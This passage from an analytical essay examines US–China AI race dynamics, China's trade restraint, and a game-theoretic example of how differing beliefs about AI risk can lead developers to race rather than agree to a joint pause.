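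China's restraint has so far been in trade. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on exporting several critical minerals to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient and still had many options. This is much closer to the conditional cooperation that game theorists describe than anything either country has done about AI development. Each government publishes its trade restrictions, so the other can retaliate quickly, and Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December. China can cooperate in this way without much trust in American intentions, but a secret training run would be much harder to answer in the same way.

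### The beliefs behind the conduct

The record would be a better test if every important actor had accepted the danger and knew that the others had too. But public statements don't reliably show what they believe. Company heads can exaggerate the risk to win support for rules that suit them, or play it down to reassure investors, and governments reveal even less about what their leaders privately think. Two leaders can also give the same warning when one has a cyberattack in mind and the other human extinction.

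All the actors may race even if only some of them doubt the danger. Suppose five developers are in a version of the example race game where a single racer does as much harm as several. Three of them correctly believe that the risk is 0.5, and two think it is 0.1. The two sceptics race because they think racing is the best choice whatever the others do. The other three would join a pause that included everyone, but they race too because they expect the sceptics to continue. Convincing the sceptics that the risk is 0.5 could make a joint pause possible. An outsider would see the same five racers if all of them put the risk at 0.5 but distrusted each other, and better evidence of the danger would not be enough to stop them. The outsider would also see five racers if the risk really was 0.1 and they all knew it, but then there would be no evidence of a greater danger to find.

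Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly proposed a joint pause on AI with inspections, backed by its own companies' prior agreement to comply. Truman made no such offer about the hydrogen bomb before the first test. An offer like this would reveal more than another warning, because a refusal would at least show that the other side objected to those terms.
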